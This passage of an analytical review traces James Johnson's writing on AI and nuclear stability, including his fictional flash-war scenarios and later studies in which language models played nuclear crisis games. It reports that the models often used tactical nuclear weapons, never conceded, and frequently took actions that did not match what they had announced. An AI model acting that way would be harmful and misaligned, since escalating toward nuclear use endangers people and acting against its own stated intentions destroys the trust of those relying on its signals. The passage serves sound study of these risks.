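Other writers expect AI to help. Cox and Williams argued in *The Washington Quarterly* in 2021 that it can strengthen nuclear stability. Scharre and Depp wrote in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that AI could improve early warning and make second-strike forces more resilient, provided that governments implement it properly. By assuming proper implementation, they leave out some of the carelessness Johnson fears.

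His other reply is that a rival will see such improvements as a threat. This argument is strong for sensors and tracking software, which can help an attacker as well as a defender, but weaker for software that protects a command network from hackers, because it does not help its owner find anyone else's weapons.

### What became of the remedies

Johnson calls on the great powers, especially the United States and China, to coordinate confidence-building measures, which are steps short of formal arms control that reduce the risk of unintended war. He also wants an international framework of rules and transparency for military AI, including what designers build into their algorithms. He doesn't propose any particular measure, but Horowitz lists the four usual kinds: sharing information, allowing inspections or observers, setting rules for military operations, and limiting the readiness of forces.

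Governments have since made some progress on shared principles. In February 2023, the US State Department issued a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which sixty countries have endorsed. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons (Ford 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*). Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. Perry World House is less enthusiastic, noting that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow machines that launch nuclear weapons by themselves but have not formally committed to renouncing them.

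Donald Trump and Xi went a little further in 2026. After a summit in Washington in September, their governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 understanding because it extends to conventional war, but neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

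Vladimir Putin joined them in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the three presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not mention AI. It sets out no steps for limiting arsenals or managing the risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts to their own arsenals, which may be a sign of movement.

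By late 2026 the great powers had principles, a planned channel for incidents and a promise to talk. They had not announced inspections of military AI, limits on it, or anything like the transparency about algorithms that Johnson wanted. Such transparency has a drawback, because information that makes an opponent's AI safer may also, Horowitz warns, make it more effective.

The promises of human control also fail to address much of the danger that Johnson describes. A country whose mobile missiles can be found by AI will be no less frightened of a conventional strike because a human has to approve it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) also argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough. It recommends regular independent reviews of each country's nuclear systems, which a government could carry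 out without waiting for its rivals.

For incidents like the drone seizure, Horowitz proposes an agreement modelled on the Cold War US-Soviet naval accord on incidents at sea. Each side would share information about the autonomous systems it deploys and notify the other of accidents. He expects this to work best in peacetime, partly because nobody can tell from the outside how autonomous a vessel is. The United States and China already have rules for encounters between their crews at sea and in the air. Their officers met in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026 to review them. China Military Online's report on the meeting, *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), does not mention drones or AI.

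## 2021 to 2026: AI and the Bomb and the turn to generative AI

### The 2021 restatement

Johnson restated the article's argument in September 2021 for a University of Aberdeen blog. He kept the claim that AI amplifies other weapons but gave more weight to perception, as Geist and Lohn had in 2018. He argues that a drone swarm that could not destroy a rival's missiles, and was not built to, would still create destabilising distrust if the rival believed otherwise.

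Because Johnson now puts perception at the centre of his argument, a critic would need evidence of what governments believe, which they rarely publish. This emphasis also gives him a better reason to attack Skynet stories, since a government that believes exaggerated claims about AI may act on them.

His book of the same year, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, examined how AI, together with cyber weapons, drone swarms, big-data analytics and quantum communications, could affect nuclear stability.

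### What AI and the Bomb keeps and adds

The first chapter of Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* (2023) is titled "Strategic stability: A perfect storm of nuclear risk?". Judging by a chapter-by-chapter summary on the website Stratheia, the chapter seems to keep most of the 2020 article, including the dangerous features of AI, the two conditions that make them worse and the call for confidence-building measures, though Johnson now warns that these measures might not work.

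The chapter adds a discussion of arms-race stability, meaning the absence of pressure to build more or better weapons. According to Stratheia, Johnson also defines strategic stability more broadly, in terms of what encourages or discourages provocative and escalatory behaviour. AI that causes an arms race is destabilising under this definition even if neither side is tempted to fire, whereas the 2020 definition counted AI as destabilising only if it gave a state a reason to launch a nuclear first strike. The broader definition makes the thesis easier to support but less informative about the risk of nuclear war.

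The book's use of "AI" causes a more serious problem. According to a review in Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), Johnson uses the term as shorthand for a group of technologies, including cyberspace, space technology, GPS and 3D printing. Yet the amplifier claim is that AI makes other technologies more dangerous. If "AI" includes some of those technologies, nobody can tell how much of the danger comes from the software.

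Inadvertent escalation was one of several concerns in the 2020 article and becomes the main model of nuclear risk in *AI and the Bomb*. Johnson takes the idea from the political scientist Barry Posen and combines it with the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder", which describes conflict as a climb from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. Johnson argues that AI adds new rungs and shortcuts, so two governments may disagree about which rung they are on. Suppose one state uses AI to imitate an enemy general's voice and send false orders. The sender may consider this propaganda while the victim considers it an attack on its military command, and Kahn's ladder can't settle the disagreement because it has no rung for such an act.

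The book also describes an "AI-security dilemma". In an ordinary security dilemma, the steps one state takes to defend itself make others feel threatened. Johnson thinks AI makes this worse in three ways. Sudden breakthroughs are possible, so states fear coming second. Civilian technology, such as commercial satellite data, has military uses, so a rival may mistake a peaceful project for a hostile one. And private companies drive much of the progress, so governments come to fear decisions made by companies rather than by other governments.

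There is good evidence that leaders fear coming second in AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that China deters the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, but that leaders would not tolerate having only 16 percent of a rival's AI capability. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a better model than Americans had expected, commentators called it a "Sputnik moment".

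To support the fear of companies, Arms Control Today cites Elon Musk's change to the operations of the Starlink satellite network, apparently in response to a nuclear threat from Vladimir Putin. This is a striking case of a businessman's decision affecting a war involving a nuclear power. But it shows dependence on a supplier more than a security dilemma, in which each side arms because the other does.

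The last addition is catalytic war, in which a third party provokes nuclear-armed states into fighting each other. At a seminar reported in NTI's *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence*, Johnson said that a non-state group could use AI to spread false information or to damage early-warning satellites and radars. The victim might blame its main rival and put its forces on higher alert, and the rival might then do the same. The 2020 article dealt with rivalries among nuclear-armed states, and catalytic war adds any government or armed group able to deceive one of them.

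Johnson's examples are less persuasive than the mechanism. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023) he cites Russia's false claim that Ukraine was building a "dirty bomb" (a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material) and Volodymyr Zelensky's allegation that Russia had planted explosives at a nuclear power plant. Governments already at war made both statements openly, and neither statement required AI. AI Frontiers reports a closer case, in which American and Pakistani leaders reacted to AI-generated images online and spread them. This shows that AI can fool the leaders of nuclear powers, although reacting to a picture is much less serious than putting missiles on alert.

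Johnson also became more specific about remedies. At the NTI seminar he recommended stronger protection against cyber attack, authentication codes for nuclear command, safeguards to limit the effects of errors, and talks that might lead to arms control. He added that AI could improve safety and reduce human error. Arms Control Today reports that he suggests banning AI enhancements to nuclear deterrence capabilities as a possible first step. A broad ban could rule out some uses he wants to encourage, such as software that filters out false warnings.

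Published reviews of *AI and the Bomb* were mostly positive. *Arms Control Today* called it "the most important book about preventing nuclear war" of recent years. In *International Affairs*, Anna Nadibaidze thought Johnson seemed to be writing for theorists and scholars but that policymakers should read him too. M. E. Carranza called the book "excellent" in *Choice*. Booksellers use both of these comments to advertise the book, so the comments are not a fair sample of reviewers' opinions.

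Lonergan and Lonergan (2025) reviewed the book for a journal of the American Political Science Association. Six months later, Erica Lonergan, one of the reviewers, complained in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) of "a great deal of hype" about military AI's effect on deterrence. Her example was the idea that a rival's progress towards superintelligence could create an opportunity for a disarming preventive strike, not Johnson's book.

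### The flash wars

*AI and the Bomb* opens with a fictional "flash war" between China and the United States in June 2025. It lasts less than two hours and kills millions, and afterwards nobody on either side can explain what happened. Johnson tells a similar story, the "2030 Flash War", in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, a policy note of April 2025 for a commission on military AI set up by the Dutch government. (Scharre and Depp's 2024 report has the same title.)

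The story begins when a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel during a routine exercise. This recalls the 2020 article's point that states have no agreed rules for incidents involving autonomous vehicles.

China's AI command systems classify the collision as a deliberate provocation and recommend mobilising missile defences and sending drones to watch the Taiwanese navy. Johnson uses this response to illustrate non-human decision-making. The software has the facts of the collision but does not account for the possibility that it was an accident.

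Taiwan's systems classify the Chinese moves as aggression and automatically deploy coastal missile batteries. Each side's step is largely defensive but looks threatening to the other. Johnson expected this in 2020 of rivals that assume the worst.

The systems on both sides then misclassify routine manoeuvres as preparations to attack. Recommendations arrive faster than officers can assess them, and diplomacy falls behind. This is the machine speed that the 2020 article describes. Within 48 hours there is a limited nuclear exchange.

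Johnson's story illustrates how machines might start a conventional fight, but he does not explain why the fight would turn nuclear, though this last step most needs explaining. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and the United States does not appear in the story, so it is unclear who exchanges nuclear strikes with China. The story also leaves out the amplifier claim, since nobody uses AI to find mobile launchers and no government fears losing its ability to retaliate.

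In the note's other scenario, "Operation Island Freedom", the United States does take part. An American ship's AI mistakes Chinese reconnaissance drones for an attack and destroys several of them. China's AI recommends a limited nuclear demonstration, which goes ahead before the human operators fully understand the situation. This requires China to have given up the human control that Xi Jinping endorsed in 2024 and to be willing to use nuclear weapons in a limited way. Johnson found little evidence of such willingness in 2020, but he now cites a wargame by the research organisation CNAS, which suggested that China might conduct such a demonstration in a war over Taiwan despite its no-first-use pledge.

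This story shows that its chain of events is conceivable and which links are weak, but fiction cannot show that the chain is likely or that AI makes it likely. Johnson decides what the software gets wrong, and he could as easily have written a story in which it recognises an accident and calms everyone down. He claims too much when he writes that the scenarios "demonstrate" how AI accelerates escalation.

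### Synthetic foresight

The 2020 article appeared before language models were in wide use. In *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (May 2026), Johnson turns to generative AI, which produces new text, images and simulations instead of only classifying data. He distinguishes forecasting, which estimates how likely an event is, from foresight, which explores many possible futures so that planners are less surprised by any of them. Generative AI can produce detailed futures with percentages attached. Johnson calls this "synthetic foresight" and worries that officials will mistake an imagined future for a prediction.

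One risk is that unlikely disasters come to seem normal. If a model keeps simulating a Chinese nuclear response to American naval activity near Taiwan, planners may begin to expect one. The Irregular Warfare Center, which has taken up the idea, imagines software that finds a pre-emptive strike to be the best option in six out of ten simulations. Planners may then use that number to assess the real threat, although it doesn't measure how often a real enemy would attack.

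Another risk is that software presents an ambiguous act as clear evidence of hostility. After the American strikes on Iran in 2025, Iran attacked a US base in Qatar in a way designed to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognised the restraint, but Johnson thinks a generative system might have classified the attack simply as aggression.

The third risk is a feedback loop, in which a prediction helps cause what it predicts. In one of the article's fictional scenarios, an American system called Starfire estimates an 82 percent chance of Chinese missile strikes, and the United States raises its alert level. A Chinese system then estimates a 91 percent chance of an American strike, and China mobilises its missile brigades. This appears to confirm Starfire's prediction, and its estimate rises to 95 percent.

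Raising the estimated probability of an attack from 82 to 95 percent raises the odds from about 4.6:1 to 19:1. That is justified only if China would be about four times as likely to mobilise when planning an attack as when not planning one. But once American forces are on alert, China has good reason to mobilise either way, so the mobilisation is very weak evidence of a planned attack and the estimate should hardly have changed.

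In 2020 Johnson's main example of bias was VRYAN, which confirmed fears that Soviet officials already had. The new worry is that software will create fears its users did not have. The feedback in the flash crash came from programs reacting to one another's trades within seconds. In the Starfire scenario, people act on a prediction, and the enemy's response appears to prove it right. This could happen over several days, so a slower machine would not prevent it.

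Johnson's theory is more developed than his evidence, and some of that evidence counts against it. He cites reports that analytic tools clarified activity at Pakistani bases during a recent crisis with India, which made it less likely that anyone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations. In a 2024 wargame about Taiwan, players delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Johnson considers this delay dangerous too, because commanders need to act quickly. But if both trusting AI and pausing to check it are dangerous, it is hard to see what result would count against his theory.

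Johnson wrote the scenarios with help from ChatGPT and other language models, partly to see how they portray a nuclear crisis. He expects them to favour escalation because scholars have written far more about wars than about wars that were avoided. To test this, he would need to compare the models' stories with ones that people wrote without AI.

His remedies are mostly about people. He suggests borrowing checklists from aviation and "diagnostic timeouts" from medicine, so that leaders stop to question a recommendation before acting on it. He also wants wargames that test how different combinations of people and machines behave.

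### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers had already begun to run such games with only AI players. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites *AI and the Bomb* among works that had to theorise about how AI would reason in a crisis. To get evidence, Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Both players moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

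At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lower step that the game's random accidents turned into all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When a player took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

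Overall, the models' actions matched their announcements about 70 percent of the time. Claude's matched 84 percent of the time when little was at stake, but its more escalatory actions usually went beyond what it had announced. Gemini's matched only half the time. If governments relied on such models to manage a crisis, they would find it hard to trust each other's signals.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed more with the circumstances than the other models' did. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 percent of its games. This fits Johnson's concern about time pressure, but the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

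The rules also favoured escalation. The player who took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game. A player that conceded while its opponent advanced lost territory, so the models' refusal to concede may reflect the scoring as much as their own tendencies. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions on every point, and newer models have since replaced all three.

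A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), had less alarming results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. The models recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model.

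The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Payne counted games while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include at least one nuclear strike. The rest of the gap could come from the scoring, opponents who escalate, or differences between the models, since only GPT-5.2 was used in both studies.

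The benchmark's most useful finding for Johnson's argument is that models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks only once gets a confident answer and no sign that another run might give a different one.

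The models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because the two countries have different nuclear strategies. They also admit that no one would use these systems by asking a single multiple-choice question.

AI Frontiers objects that such studies provide little evidence of how a government would decide. It argues that leaders would not hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgement, and that autocrats would be especially reluctant. It cites a review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It does take seriously the dangers of arms racing, miscalculation and faster weapons, such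 as hypersonic missiles that could leave leaders less than ten minutes to respond. These concerns are very close to those Johnson raised in 2020.

The objection is strong against anyone who treats Payne's games as a forecast, though Payne does not. It is weaker against the 2026 article, because Johnson fears that software will shape a leader's judgement long before the decision, through the assessments and options that staff prepare. This could affect even a president who would never obey a machine, since software may have helped write the briefings the president reads.

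RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* defends simulations on different grounds, as a way to test strategic ideas across many scenarios while leaving the decisions to people. Payne agrees, provided that researchers first establish where the models do and do not reason like people. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios as the models. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China wargame without nuclear options and found that the models could be more aggressive.
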